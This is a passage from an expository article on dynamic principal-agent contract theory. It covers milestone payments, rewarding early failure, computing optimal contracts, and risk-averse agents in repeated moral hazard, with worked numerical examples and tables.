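Another of Zhang and Fang's examples concerns the cost of inducing a particular plan. The agent can begin in two ways, both free. Route A leads to an easy finish with probability 0.9 and to a dead end otherwise. Route B leads to an easy finish with probability 0.5 and to a hard one otherwise. The project always succeeds after an easy finish, at no cost to the agent, and always fails after a dead end. After a hard finish, it succeeds if and only if the agent makes an effort that costs 1. The principal wants the agent to take route B and make the effort when necessary, because the project then always succeeds.

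Under an outcome-only contract with a bonus *b*, route A is worth 0.9*b* to the agent and route B is worth *b* − 0.5. He chooses B only if *b* is at least 5. B always succeeds, so the principal then always pays the bonus.

An additive contract needs a bonus of only 1, enough to cover the effort after a hard finish. With this bonus alone, route A would be worth 0.9 to the agent and route B 0.5. A milestone payment of 0.8 for reaching the hard finish, which he collects half the time, adds 0.4 to route B and makes the two routes equal. The expected pay is 1.4. The hard finish is the worse of route B's two possible intermediate outcomes, but it is the one that proves he took that route.

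A fully contingent contract pays 1 for success after a hard finish and nothing otherwise. The agent is then indifferent between the routes and takes B, the one the principal prefers. His expected pay of 0.5 equals his expected cost of effort, so he earns no rent.

As route A's chance of an easy finish approaches 1, the outcome-only payment grows without limit. At 0.99 it is 50, while the additive contract costs 1.49 and the fully contingent one still costs 0.5. The ratio of payments can therefore become arbitrarily large, as Zhang and Fang conclude, but the principal's gain in profit is small. She can always pay nothing and let the agent take route A, which succeeds nine times in ten in the original example. Her outcome-only profit is therefore at least 90 percent of the reward, and no contract can increase it by more than about 11 percent. She gains less from inducing route B as route A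 comes closer to certain success.

### When the agent has no choice in the first stage

Zhang and Fang also consider projects with only one possible initial action, where the intermediate outcome depends on luck alone. They show that the best additive contract then earns the principal no more than the best outcome-only contract. The agent has no initial choice to influence, and a milestone payment cannot affect the final action, so the principal gains nothing from such a payment. Zhang and Fang conclude that intermediate payments are useful mainly because the intermediate outcome reveals the initial action, and that information about how promising the project is helps only a principal who can terminate it.

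This conclusion holds for additive contracts but not for contracts in general. Suppose success is worth 3 and luck determines which of two equally likely intermediate outcomes occurs. After the first, success is certain without effort. After the second, the project succeeds if and only if the agent makes an effort that costs 1. Under an additive contract, the bonus for success must be the same after both outcomes. The principal does best to set it at 1, which earns her 3 − 1 = 2, compared with 1.5 if she offers no bonus. A fully contingent contract can pay 1 only for success after the second outcome. The agent still makes the effort when it is necessary, and the principal earns 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, the entire surplus.

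The intermediate outcome is useful here for the same reason as the broken part in Holmstrom's example. Success proves effort after the second outcome but is no evidence of it after the first. The principal cannot use this difference in an additive contract. Holmstrom remarked that an informative signal may be worthless if the principal limits herself in advance to a simple class of contracts.

### When not to reward early success

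A pass is the best evidence that the student prepared, but in other projects an early success may suggest that the agent did what the principal did not want. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) studies an agent who works for two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period he can be idle, use a conventional method with a known chance of success, or try a new method with an unknown one. At first the new method is less likely to succeed than the conventional one, but after one success it looks better. The principal wants the agent to start with the new method, keep it if it succeeds, and switch to the conventional one if it fails. The agent is risk-neutral and cannot be fined.

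Manso shows that the cheapest contract pays nothing for a success in the first period. It pays for two successes in a row. It also pays for a success after a failure, because the agent needs a reason to work after a failed experiment.

Suppose the conventional method succeeds half the time, while the new one has a 0.4 probability of always working and otherwise never works. Each method costs the agent 1 per period, and an idle agent succeeds with probability 0.1. Manso's formulas then give a payment of 3.93 for two successes and 2.50 for a failure followed by a success. The agent earns nothing for any other result, including a success followed by a failure, so his pay depends on the order of the results as well as their number.

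Manso gives two reasons for withholding pay after an early success. One is that such pay favours the conventional method, which is more likely to succeed at first. Suppose the principal paid 2.50 of the 3.93 straight after the first success and the other 1.43 after the second. An agent who followed her plan would still expect a net gain of 0.32. But he would now abandon the experiment, because he could expect 0.45 by using the conventional method first, collecting the 2.50 if it succeeded and then doing nothing.

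The other reason is that the second result adds information about the first action. An early success is four times as likely with the new method as with idleness, but two successes in a row are eight times as likely under the principal's plan as for an agent who idles first and then uses the conventional method. In Manso's model, an agent who has succeeded with the new method knows that it works and can use it again, while one who succeeded by luck some other way has learned nothing about it. In Zhang and Fang's model, by contrast, the final outcome adds no information about the initial action once the intermediate outcome is known.

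The principal may even have to reward early failure. Manso calls an experiment radical if a first-period failure is stronger evidence than two successes that the agent tried the new method instead of the conventional one. Suppose the conventional method succeeds with probability 0.7, and the new one always works with probability 0.6 or never does. Experimenting then makes an early failure 0.4/0.3 ≈ 1.33 times as likely and two successes only 0.6/0.49 ≈ 1.22 times as likely, so the experiment is radical. If the new method is also so burdensome that the agent would otherwise stay with the conventional one, the cheapest contract pays him for failing in the first period. Because this payment makes idleness more attractive, the principal also has to raise the reward for two successes.

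These results depend partly on the assumption that each period has only two possible outcomes. Manso notes that if the new method could produce an early success larger than any the conventional method could produce, the principal might want to reward that success. He expects such successes to be rare, so he expects rewards for early failure to be more common in practice.

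## How is the best contract found when the agent cannot be fined?

When the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability, the principal can use a general method based on backward induction, which is also how the agent plans his actions. For each intermediate outcome, she works out the smallest expected payoff she must leave him to get the final action she wants. She then decides how much more to leave him, and after which outcomes, so that he takes the right initial action. This gives the best fully contingent contract, provided she keeps to it until the end.

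### The two steps

The first step takes one intermediate outcome *s* and one final action *j* at a time. After *s*, only one stage remains, so the linear program for one-stage contracts finds the cheapest payments that induce *j*. The agent's smallest rent from *j*, written ρⱼˢ, is the expected value of these payments minus the cost of the action. This rent is zero for doing nothing. The principal can leave the agent more than ρⱼˢ by adding a milestone payment, but not less, so action *j* is compatible with any continuation utility of at least ρⱼˢ.

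In the second step, let uₛ be the agent's continuation utility at *s*, including any milestone payment. To induce initial action *i*, followed by a chosen final action at each intermediate outcome, the principal solves

minimise Σₛ Fᵢₛ uₛ

subject to Σₛ Fᵢₛ uₛ − cᵢ ≥ Σₛ Fᵢ′ₛ uₛ − cᵢ′ for every other initial action *i′*,

and uₛ ≥ ρⱼˢ for every *s*, where *j* is the final action she wants at *s*.

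This program differs from the one-stage program only in its last line, where the least the agent can get is the rent from the first step instead of zero. The principal's profit from a plan is its surplus minus the agent's overall expected gain, and she chooses the plan with the highest profit.

The program can be solved by hand if the agent initially chooses between effort and idleness and the intermediate outcome is either good or bad. Let effort cost *c* and raise the chance of the good outcome from p₀ to p₁. The agent works only if the good outcome is worth at least D = c/(p₁ − p₀) more to him than the bad one. Let ρ_G and ρ_B be the smallest rents after the good and bad outcomes. The principal then leaves him ρ_B after the bad outcome and the larger of ρ_B + D and ρ_G after the good one.

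A rent of at most ρ_B + D after the good outcome therefore costs the principal nothing extra. She has to promise the agent that much anyway to make him work in the first stage, and she can deliver it as pay for the second stage. *Midterm Review* describes such rents as doing "double duty".

A rent after the bad outcome has the opposite effect. It makes failure more comfortable, so the reward for the good outcome has to rise by the same amount to keep the gap at D. When the good outcome is worth ρ_B + D, the agent's overall rent is

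ρ_B + c × p₀/(p₁ − p₀).

The first term is the full rent after failure, no matter how rarely failure occurs. The second term is the rent from a one-stage contract for the initial effort.

### The student's project again

In the original project, a student who has passed the review has nothing left to do, so the teacher has no second-stage rent to use as a reward. Suppose instead that after a pass the program works with probability 0.7 if he does nothing, and for certain if he makes an effort costing 0.6. On its own, this stage requires a bonus of 0.6/0.3 = 2, which leaves him a rent of 1.4.

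A teacher who designed the two stages separately would pay 2 for a pass and another 2 for a working program after it. The second payment would give the student a rent of 1.4 after a pass, so his overall rent would be 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26. But a pass needs to be worth only 2 to him in total for him to prepare for the review, and the rent from the second stage can count towards that. The teacher can therefore replace both payments with a single bonus of 2.6 for a working program after a pass, which is worth exactly 2 to the student net of the cost of effort. He then works in both stages and earns no rent, and the teacher's profit rises from 0.95 to 2.21.

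In the original project, the teacher must leave the student a rent of at least 0.286 to make him work after a failed review. A student who does not prepare is certain to fail the review, so he can collect this rent without preparing. To get him to prepare, she must raise the value of a pass from 2 to 2.286. The cheapest payments are a bonus for a working program of 2.286 after a pass and 2.857 after a fail. Although the bonus is larger after a fail, a pass is worth more to the student because after a pass the program is certain to work and he has no further costs.

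The student's overall rent is therefore 0.286, although he fails the review only one time in ten. Of this, only 0.029 is the expected rent after a fail, and the other 0.257 is the increase in his expected reward after a pass. Since effort after a fail adds only 0.15 to the surplus, inducing it lowers the teacher's profit from 2.75 to 2.614, so she does better to let the student give up after a fail.

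| The student's effort | Surplus | Student's rent | Profit, fully contingent | Profit, outcome-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After a fail only | 2.00 | 0.286 | 1.714 | Not possible |
| Before the review only | 2.75 | 0 | 2.75 | 2.53 |
| Before the review and after a fail | 2.90 | 0.286 | 2.614 | 2.10 |

The best fully contingent contract thus earns the teacher 2.75, the same as the best additive one. Being able to set different bonuses after a pass and a fail would help her most with the plan in the last row, where it adds about 0.51, but she does not choose that plan.

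The principal would want effort after a fail if the program were valuable enough. If success is worth *r*, this effort increases the expected surplus by 0.1 × (0.7r − 2), which covers the rent of 0.286 only if *r* is above about 6.94, although effort is efficient as soon as *r* exceeds 2/0.7 ≈ 2.86.

A third threshold, at about *r* = 3.27, lies between these two. A teacher who wrote her first contract after the student had failed would pay for effort if *r* were above it, because the payment could no longer weaken his incentive to work at the start. Since *r* is actually 5, she would want to change the contract once he has failed, which is why the method assumes that she keeps to it.

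### Two stages with no technical link

The student's effort is all or nothing, so the teacher must either pay the whole rent after a fail or do without the effort. Ohlendorf and Schmitz let the agent vary his effort continuously. In each of two periods he chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which is also his probability of success. The cost of effort, c(e), rises ever more steeply as *e* increases. A success in either period earns the principal R, and the first result doesn't affect the costs or the chances of success in the second period.

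In a single period with a bonus *t* for success, the agent raises his effort until the marginal cost c′(e) equals *t*. The principal can therefore think of herself as choosing the effort and paying the bonus c′(e) that goes with it. Her profit, the agent's rent and the surplus are

P(e) = e(R − c′(e)), A(e) = e c′(e) − c(e), and S(e) = eR − c(e) = P(e) + A(e).

If c(e) = e²/2, R = 1, and the second period costs nothing to run, the first-best effort is 1 and the surplus is 0.5. The principal's profit is e − e², which is highest at an effort of 0.5. She then earns 0.25 and the agent earns 0.125. More effort would increase the surplus, but she would have to pay a larger bonus for every success.

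The first step is now to find the principal's best second-period payoff for each continuation utility *a* that she might leave the agent. Ohlendorf and Schmitz call this function π(a). Up to the rent that goes with first-best effort, the best way to give the agent *a* is to choose the bonus whose rent is exactly *a*. Extra money then buys extra effort, which a cash gift would not do. Beyond that point more effort would be wasteful, so the principal keeps effort at the first best and adds cash. In the example,

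π(a) = √(2a) − 2a if *a* is at most 0.5, and π(a) = 0.5 − a if it is larger.

| Agent's continuation utility *a* | Second-period effort | Principal's payoff π(a) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.18 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 1 | −0.17 |

(When the second period is costly to run, the principal may instead give the agent a small *a* by continuing the project only with some probability.)

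In the second step the principal chooses a₁, the agent's continuation utility after a first-period success, and a₀, the one after a failure. His first-period effort e₁ satisfies c′(e₁) = a₁ − a₀, and she maximises

e₁ (R + π(a₁)) + (1 − e₁) π(a₀).

If the principal repeated the one-period contract, the agent would expect 0.125 from the second period whatever happened in the first. She can do better because her second-period profit, π, is flat at its peak. Lowering his second-period effort from 0.5 to 0.4 after a failure costs her only 0.01 of that profit, but it punishes the failure by reducing his expected payoff by 0.045. Raising his effort from 0.5 to 0.6 after a success also costs her 0.01 and adds 0.055 to his reward for succeeding. Both changes motivate first-period effort more cheaply than a cash bonus.

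Proposition 1 of Ohlendorf and Schmitz gives the resulting order for any cost function of the kind they consider. If the project continues after a failure,

effort after a success > first-period effort > one-period effort > effort after a failure > 0,

and effort after a success is at most the first best. First-period effort exceeds the one-period level because incentives for it are now cheaper.

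The example has an exact solution. First-period effort exceeds 0.5, so a₁ does too, and effort after a success must be 1. Let *x* be the effort after a failure, so that a₀ = x²/2 and a₁ = e₁ + x²/2. The conditions for a maximum then become

2e₁ = 1.5 − x + x²/2 and x = (1 − e₁)/(2 − e₁).

Eliminating e₁ leaves x³ − 3x² − 3x + 1 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is x = 2 − √3 ≈ 0.268. First-period effort is then (3 − √3)/2 ≈ 0.634.

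| | One-period contract, repeated | Best two-period contract | First best |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-period effort | 0.5 | 0.634 | 1 |
| Effort after a success | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Effort after a failure | 0.5 | 0.268 | 1 |
| Surplus | 0.750 | 0.835 | 1 |
| Agent's rent | 0.250 | 0.237 | 0 |
| Principal's profit | 0.500 | 0.598 | 1 |

Most of the principal's gain comes from a larger surplus, and the agent is only slightly worse off. She pays him 0.170 in cash for a first-period success. If he then succeeds again, he gets another 1, the entire return from the second period, while a success after a failure earns him only 0.268. A first-period success is worth 0.670 to him, most of which (0.5) is second-period rent, and a first-period failure is still worth 0.036.

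The principal would earn less if she eliminated that last 0.036, because the first small amount of rent after a failure induces a lot of effort for its size. With no rent after a failure, the agent would raise his first-period effort to 0.75 but do no work in the second period after a failure. Her profit would then be 0.5625, which is still more than she would get by repeating the one-period contract. The student's teacher cannot motivate him with such a small rent, because the smallest rent that gets any effort from the student is 0.286.

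Across many such pairs of principal and agent, those that succeeded early would be more likely to succeed later. Ohlendorf and Schmitz call this a "hot hand" effect, after the belief that a basketball player who has just scored is more likely to score again. The pattern comes only from the contract, since all agents and projects in the model are identical, but an outsider might conclude that successful agents were more able or had better projects. This dependence on past outcomes was already familiar from models with risk-averse agents, where it has a different cause.

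The result depends on the principal being able to commit to the contract. After a failure, she and the agent would both gain by going back to an effort of 0.5, and an agent who expected this would work less in the first period. Ohlendorf and Schmitz show that a principal who can commit never prefers a project with a lower return R, other things being equal. She could offer the same contract for the higher-return project, get the same effort and collect more.

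### When there is a limit on bonuses

In these examples the principal can raise the agent's continuation utility as much as she likes by adding cash, but in *Midterm Review* each payment has a fixed maximum. The second-stage rents then have an upper limit as well as a lower one, and the principal has more reason to use them as rewards because the cash she can pay is limited.

Suppose that the output of the second stage averages 1 if the agent works and 0 if he does not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Work costs him 0.3, and the principal can pay him at most 1. The cheapest contract pays the full 1 if output clears a bar. Two bars give him just enough reason to work:

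| Bar for output | Chance of payment if he works | Chance if he is idle, which equals his rent | Principal's second-stage profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| −0.23 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.11 |

The agent works under both, so the surplus is the same 0.7. Only its division differs. The principal can therefore reward a good review score with an easier standard, without paying a larger prize and without losing any output. For a given score, each unit of rent has a constant value to her as an incentive, so she wants to give the agent either as little rent or as much as possible. Scores that lead to further work therefore lead to one of only two standards, the hard one or the easy one. (The contract may also end the work early, after very bad or very good scores.)

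In the same model, second-stage rents are useless if the maximum payment is high enough. The principal then does best to hold no review and pay only for the final result. She can promise a very large payment for output so high that an idle agent would almost never reach it. As the maximum rises, the rent in such a contract shrinks towards zero, so she doesn't need a second use for it. This works because output is normally distributed, so a high enough result can be arbitrarily strong evidence of effort. In the student's project, after a failed review, a working program is only eight times as likely with effort as without it, so no bonus, however large, removes the rent.

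### How hard is the best contract to compute?

With two outcomes and a few actions, finding the best contract takes only simple arithmetic. With many intermediate outcomes, the difficulty depends on the kind of contract, and the simplest kind is the hardest to optimise.

Zhang and Fang show that the best outcome-only contract is APX-hard to compute, which means that even getting within some fixed percentage of the best answer is NP-hard. No known method solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every large case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

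The proof uses projects in which the intermediate outcome depends on luck alone. Finding the best outcome-only contract is then the same problem as finding the best single contract for an agent whose type the principal does not know, because each intermediate outcome, like a type, determines the agent's costs and chances. Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang (2020) proved in *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* that this problem is APX-hard, even if each type has only five actions. The best additive contract is equally hard to find, because in these projects it earns exactly as much as the best outcome-only one.

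A payment that motivates the agent after one intermediate outcome can mislead him after another. Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2021), in *Bayesian Agency*, build cases in which every type corresponds to a point in a network. Getting one type to take the profitable action requires a payment that tempts the types at neighbouring points to take an unprofitable one. The principal can therefore earn a good profit only from a set of types in which no two are neighbours, and finding a large set of this kind is a classic NP-hard problem. No fast method can guarantee much more than 1/n of the best profit, where n is the number of types, unless P = NP.

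These are worst cases, in which profits are tiny compared with the largest reward. If no reward exceeds 1, Castiglioni and colleagues show that some linear contract earns at least a fiftieth of the best profit, minus an amount smaller than one ten-millionth. Guruganesh and colleagues also give a method that is fast when either the number of types or the number of final outcomes is small. A good contract is therefore easy to find for a project that can only succeed or fail, like the student's, even with many intermediate outcomes, because the principal mainly has to find one bonus.

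In general, Zhang and Fang's method solves one linear program for every plan the agent might follow. With N₁ initial actions, N₂ final actions and S intermediate outcomes, there are N₁ × N₂ˢ plans. Three final actions and twenty intermediate outcomes require about 3.5 billion programs for each initial action.

A fully contingent contract avoids most of this, because a payment after one intermediate outcome does not affect the agent's final action after another. With only one initial action, the principal can solve a separate one-stage problem for each intermediate outcome. With several initial actions, the first-stage incentive constraints link the outcomes, because a rent after one may require a larger reward after the others. Choosing one final action for each outcome then resembles a knapsack problem, in which the surplus from each costly action is its value and the rent it gives the agent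 is its weight.

The problem becomes easy if the principal may randomise. Once the intermediate outcome is known, she draws a final action by lottery, recommends it to the agent and offers him the payments that induce it. Let xⱼˢ be the probability that she recommends *j* after *s*, and let Wⱼˢ be the surplus from that action, its expected reward minus its cost. To find the best contract that induces initial action *i*, she solves

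maximise Σₛ Fᵢₛ (Σⱼ xⱼˢ Wⱼˢ − uₛ)

subject to uₛ ≥ Σⱼ xⱼˢ ρⱼˢ and Σⱼ xⱼˢ = 1 for every *s*,

Σₛ Fᵢₛ uₛ − cᵢ ≥ Σₛ Fᵢ′ₛ uₛ − cᵢ′ for every other initial action *i′*,

and xⱼˢ ≥ 0 for every *j* and *s*.

Every line is a weighted sum of the unknowns, so this is a linear program. The program follows from the definitions. Before the recommendation is drawn, the least the agent can expect at *s* is the average of the rents for the possible recommendations. He follows each recommendation because its payments make the action worthwhile, and he does so whatever his initial action was, since that action affects the second stage only through *s*. He therefore cares only about the continuation utilities uₛ when he chooses the initial action.

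The principal solves this program once for each initial action and keeps the most profitable result. With three final actions and twenty intermediate outcomes, the program has 80 unknowns. The rents come from 60 small one-stage programs, which she needs to solve only once. She could also include those in the main program by using as unknowns the products of each payment and the probability of the recommendation it goes with.

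The principal needs a lottery after at most N₁ − 1 intermediate outcomes, so she needs at most one lottery if the agent chooses only between effort and idleness at the start. This bound comes from counting the unknowns and constraints in the linear program, with every inequality written as an equation that has an extra unknown for the slack. If a linear program in this form has a best solution, it has one with no more positive unknowns than constraints.

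In the student's project, if the teacher asked for effort after a fail with probability *x*, her profit would be 2.75 − 0.136*x*, so she would set *x* to zero and never ask for effort after a fail.

A lottery helps when the rent after a good outcome is slightly more than the reward needed to motivate the earlier effort. In the variant above, a student who has passed still has a 0.7 chance of success if he is idle. If the effort that makes success certain instead costs 0.9, the necessary bonus is 3 and the rent is 2.1, which is more than the 2 needed to get him to prepare. Without a lottery, the teacher's best profit is 1.85. With one, she asks for effort and offers the bonus in 20 out of 21 cases after a pass, and in the remaining case she asks for nothing and pays nothing. This makes a pass worth exactly 2 to the student. The teacher loses 0.026 of surplus but saves 0.09 of rent, so her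 profit rises to 1.914.

Roger Myerson introduced the idea of recommending actions by lottery in 1982. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2022) extends his linear program from a finite list of choices for the principal to continuous ones such as payments. It shows that the principal never needs more than one set of payments for each action she recommends to a given type of agent. In the two-stage model, this is because a risk-neutral agent values a lottery over several sets of payments for the same action exactly as much as their average.

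Randomisation also makes it tractable to design a menu of contracts for an agent who knows his own type. *Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2022) proves that the best menu without lotteries is hard even to approximate, whereas a fast method can find a menu with lotteries whose profit is as close as desired to the best possible. A best menu with lotteries may not exist, because the principal might always gain a little by promising larger payments with smaller probabilities. This cannot happen in the two-stage program above. Both parties see the intermediate outcome, so the principal has no types to separate. The program is also linear and its profit cannot exceed the surplus, so it reaches its maximum whenever its constraints can be satisfied.

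The contrast between restricted and unrestricted contracts also appears in longer projects. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent who takes many hidden actions in sequence. If pay can depend only on the project's current step and state, the principal can earn less than if it could depend on the whole history, and even an approximately best contract is NP-hard to find. With history-dependent pay, a fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best profit. The algorithm only needs to track one number, the continuation utility the principal has promised the agent, rather than the whole history.

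## What changes when the agent dislikes risk?

An agent who dislikes risk values an extra unit of money less the more he has. Pay that varies with results must therefore be higher on average than a fixed wage he likes equally well, and the difference is the risk premium. The models below have no limited liability, so the agent earns no rent, and the risk premium is the whole extra cost of inducing effort that the principal cannot observe.

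Suppose a wage of w gives the agent a utility of u(w) = 2√w. Effort lowers his utility by 1 and raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8. Elsewhere he could earn 25 for no effort, which would give him a utility of 10. If the principal could observe effort, she would pay him a fixed wage of 30.25, which gives him a utility of 11, just enough to make up for his effort. Since she cannot, his wage must give him at least 1/0.5 = 2 more units of utility after success than after failure. The contract with the lowest average wage gives him utilities of 11.4 and 9.4, through wages of 32.49 and 22.09. The average wage is 30.41, so the risk premium is 0.16. With this utility function, the premium is always a quarter of the variance of his utility from the wage. Halving the utility gap between success and failure would therefore cut the premium to a quarter of its size.

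### Moving utility between periods

In Rogerson's *Repeated Moral Hazard*, the agent does such a job twice, and both parties commit to a contract at the start. The principal pays w₁(i) after first-period result *i* and w₂(i, j) after second-period result *j*. Nothing in the first period changes how effort affects results in the second. The agent can neither save nor borrow, so he spends each wage in the period he receives it. The principal is risk-neutral and can move money freely between periods.

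Georgiadis shows step by step how Rogerson's main result follows from a small change to the contract. After one first-period result *i*, the principal lowers the agent's utility from the first wage by a small amount ε and raises his utility from the second wage by ε, whatever the second result is. The agent's total utility after *i* stays the same, so his reasons to work in the first period do not change. The utility gap between success and failure in the second period also stays the same, so he works as before then too.

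Only the principal's costs change. Let u′(w) be the agent's marginal utility, the extra utility he gets from one more unit of money. An extra unit of utility then costs her 1/u′(w). She saves ε/u′(w₁(i)) in the first period and expects to pay ε times the average of 1/u′(w₂(i, j)) in the second. If these amounts differed, she could save money by moving utility in one direction or the other. The cheapest contract therefore satisfies

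1/u′(w₁(i)) = E[1/u′(w₂(i, j)) | i] for every first-period result *i*.

The inverse of marginal utility today equals the expected inverse of marginal utility tomorrow. The condition stays the same if both parties discount the future at the same rate. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Inverse Euler equation and Savings Distortions* use the name "inverse Euler equation" because the ordinary Euler equation, for someone who saves freely, equates marginal utility itself across periods. The condition also holds when the first result changes the agent's later chances, because the argument does not depend on where the second-period probabilities come from.

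It follows that the contract has memory. If the second wage did not depend on the first result, the right-hand side would be the same after a success and after a failure. The first wage would then be the same too, and the agent would have no reason to work in the first period. (Ohlendorf and Schmitz's risk-neutral agent also has a contract with memory, but there the principal varies second-period effort to save on rent.)

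For an agent who can vary his effort continuously, lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare derive the form of the wages:

1/u′(w₁) = λ + μ₁L₁ and

1/u′(w₂) = λ + μ₁L₁ + μ₂L₂.

Here L₁ and L₂ measure how strongly each result indicates higher effort, and λ, μ₁ and μ₂ are weights from the participation and incentive constraints. The term for the first result is the same in both lines, so good or bad luck in the first period permanently raises or lowers the agent's pay.

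### Splitting the reward

For u(w) = 2√w, the inverse of marginal utility is √w, or half the agent's utility. Rogerson's condition then requires that the agent's utility from today's wage equal his average utility from tomorrow's. So the principal should split the reward of 2 for a first-period success equally, with 1 unit of utility in each period:

| First result | First wage | Second wage after a success | Second wage after a failure |
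|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 31.36 | 33.64 | 23.04 |
| Failure | 26.01 | 28.09 | 18.49 |

If the principal repeated the one-period contract, the total risk premium would be 0.32. Splitting the first-period reward replaces one gap of 2, which costs 0.16, with two gaps of 1, which cost 0.04 each. The reward for a second-period success still costs 0.16, because there is no later period to spread it over. The total falls to 0.24.

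With a risk-neutral agent, the principal could pay for an early success at once or promise the same expected amount later, but both extremes are wasteful when the agent dislikes risk. Deferring the whole reward to the second period would again bring the total premium to 0.32. The second-period bonus depends on the first result, although the agent's effort does not. A second success adds 10.60 to his wage after a first success and 9.60 after a first failure, because a better-paid agent needs more money for the same gain in utility.

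Both parties would sometimes like to leave this contract. After a first failure, the agent expects a utility of 10.2 − 1 = 9.2 from the second period but could get 10 elsewhere, so he would rather quit. After a first success, the principal expects to pay him 31.52, while a new agent on a one-period contract would cost her 30.41. The contract therefore has to bind the agent as well as the principal.

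If the contract bound the principal but not the agent, the principal would have to leave the agent with at least 10 after a failure and punish the failure entirely through the first wage. The best contract would then have a risk premium of 0.304, so the agent's freedom to quit would eliminate four-fifths of the gain from splitting the reward.

### Why the agent would like to save

An average of inverses is never smaller than the inverse of the average, a case of Jensen's inequality. Rogerson's condition therefore implies that

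u′(w₁) ≤ E[u′(w₂)],

with strict inequality whenever the second wage is uncertain. The agent would give up less utility by setting a little money aside today than he would gain by spending it tomorrow, so he would like to save. Georgiadis explains that the principal makes him consume early to keep his later wealth low, so that money still motivates him.

The contract is "front-loaded" in this sense even when average pay rises over time. In the example, an agent who succeeds in the first period gets 31.36 in that period and an average of 31.52 in the second. With logarithmic utility, average second-period pay would equal first-period pay whatever the first result, and with a more sharply curved function, such as −1/w, it would be lower.

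The principal has to monitor the agent's savings or offer a different contract, because the agent can gain by saving and then idling. After a first success, an agent with no savings is exactly indifferent between working and idling in the second period. If he secretly saves 2.84 of his first wage, a second-period failure hurts him less, and by then idling he gains 0.027 units of utility over what the contract was meant to give him. If he instead saved a little and kept working, he would gain less than 0.0001 units and do the principal no harm.

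### When short contracts are enough

Rogerson's principal acts partly as the agent's bank. Hart and Holmstrom report that a real bank can take over this role if periods are independent and the agent can borrow and save at the same interest rate as the principal. A series of one-period contracts then does as well as a single long-term contract. The principal rearranges the payments so that she settles her account with the agent in every period, and the agent borrows and saves to restore his original pattern of consumption.

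In the example, with an interest rate of zero, she could use these contracts:

| First result | First wage | Saved (+) or borrowed (−) | Second wage after a success | Second wage after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 32.37 | +1.01 | 32.63 | 22.03 |
| Failure | 22.17 | −3.84 | 31.93 | 22.33 |

The agent consumes exactly what he would have consumed under the long contract, and the principal's expected cost is the same 60.74. But now the agent has no reason to leave halfway, because the punishment for failure is a debt to the bank, which he owes wherever he works. An agent who has succeeded could take the outside job and spend 25 + 1.01 = 26.01, for a utility of 10.2, which is also what he expects if he stays. One who has failed could spend 25 − 3.84 = 21.16, for a utility of 9.2, again the same as if he stays. After a success, the principal could still save by replacing the agent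 with a new one who has no savings, but only 0.10 instead of 1.11. The second-period contract is the one she would choose at that point for an agent with those savings or that debt.

In this version, the contract must specify how much the agent saves or borrows. Malcomson and Spinnewyn (1988) assume that a court can verify these amounts. The lecture notes *Dynamic Moral Hazard* make the same assumption and show that the problem then separates into an incentive problem and a consumption-smoothing problem.

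Fudenberg, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1990), in *Short-term contracts and long-term agency relationships*, let the agent keep his savings private. Their result needs more conditions, which the MIT lecture notes list. The parties must be able to base pay on all public information, and each must know the technology and the other's preferences whenever they sign a new contract. The result also needs a technical condition, which holds if, for example, utility is additive over time and has no lower bound, so that the principal can always punish the agent more.

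Secret savings can violate the condition on preferences, because the principal then does not know how much a given bonus means to the agent. They do no such damage if the agent has constant absolute risk aversion, which means that his dislike of a given gamble does not depend on his wealth. *Optimal Project Management* (2026) uses an agent of this kind and shows how much saving can reduce the risk premium. If his pay moves by *b* for each unit of performance and performance has variance σ² per unit of time, compensating him for the risk costs

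½ηr b²σ² per unit of time,

where η is his risk aversion and *r* the interest rate. The factor *r* appears because he spreads any gain or loss over all his future consumption. With an interest rate of 5 percent, the premium is a twentieth of what it would be without this factor.

Even agents without access to credit can do without very long contracts. Salanie and Rey (1990), in *Long-term, Short-term and Renegotiation*, study contracts that cover the current period and the next, and that the parties may replace by mutual consent after each period. A chain of these overlapping contracts can achieve as much as a single contract covering a relationship of three or more periods. Each contract lets the agent save with the principal or borrow from her, since she can pay less now and promise more next period, or the reverse. The result requires that payments can vary widely enough, that the parties'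 interests conflict, and that neither has relevant private information when they sign. Rogerson's model meets the last requirement, because the agent learns nothing about the next period from a hidden action in this one.

*Repeated Moral Hazard* (Chiappori et al., 1994) gives two necessary conditions for one-period contracts to replace the best long-term contract. The parties must never both want to change the long-term contract partway through, and the agent must be able to smooth his consumption efficiently without it. Access to credit helps with smoothing but can violate the first condition. An agent who plans to work saves less than one who plans to idle, and once he has saved little, he strictly prefers to work. The principal could then offer him a safer contract that still made him work, and both would gain. However, an agent who expects this offer has less to fear from idling. When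 the unobserved history of the relationship gives the agent this sort of private information, Chiappori et al. find that the best renegotiation-proof contract induces only the minimum effort, unless the agent randomises his savings.

Hart and Holmstrom call free access to credit "rather unrealistic". From these results they conclude only that, since long contracts are common, people probably sign them for reasons other than income smoothing. One such reason is that today's work can have lasting effects.

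### When the first action has lasting effects

Mukoyama and Şahin let first-period effort affect the second-period result directly. Suppose that effort still raises the chance of a first-period success from 0.3 to 0.8 and costs 1 in each period, while the chance of a second-period success depends on both efforts:

| | Works in the second period | Idles in the second period |
|---|---|---|
| Worked in the first period | 0.8 | 0.5 |
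| Idled in the first period | 0.4 | 0.1 |

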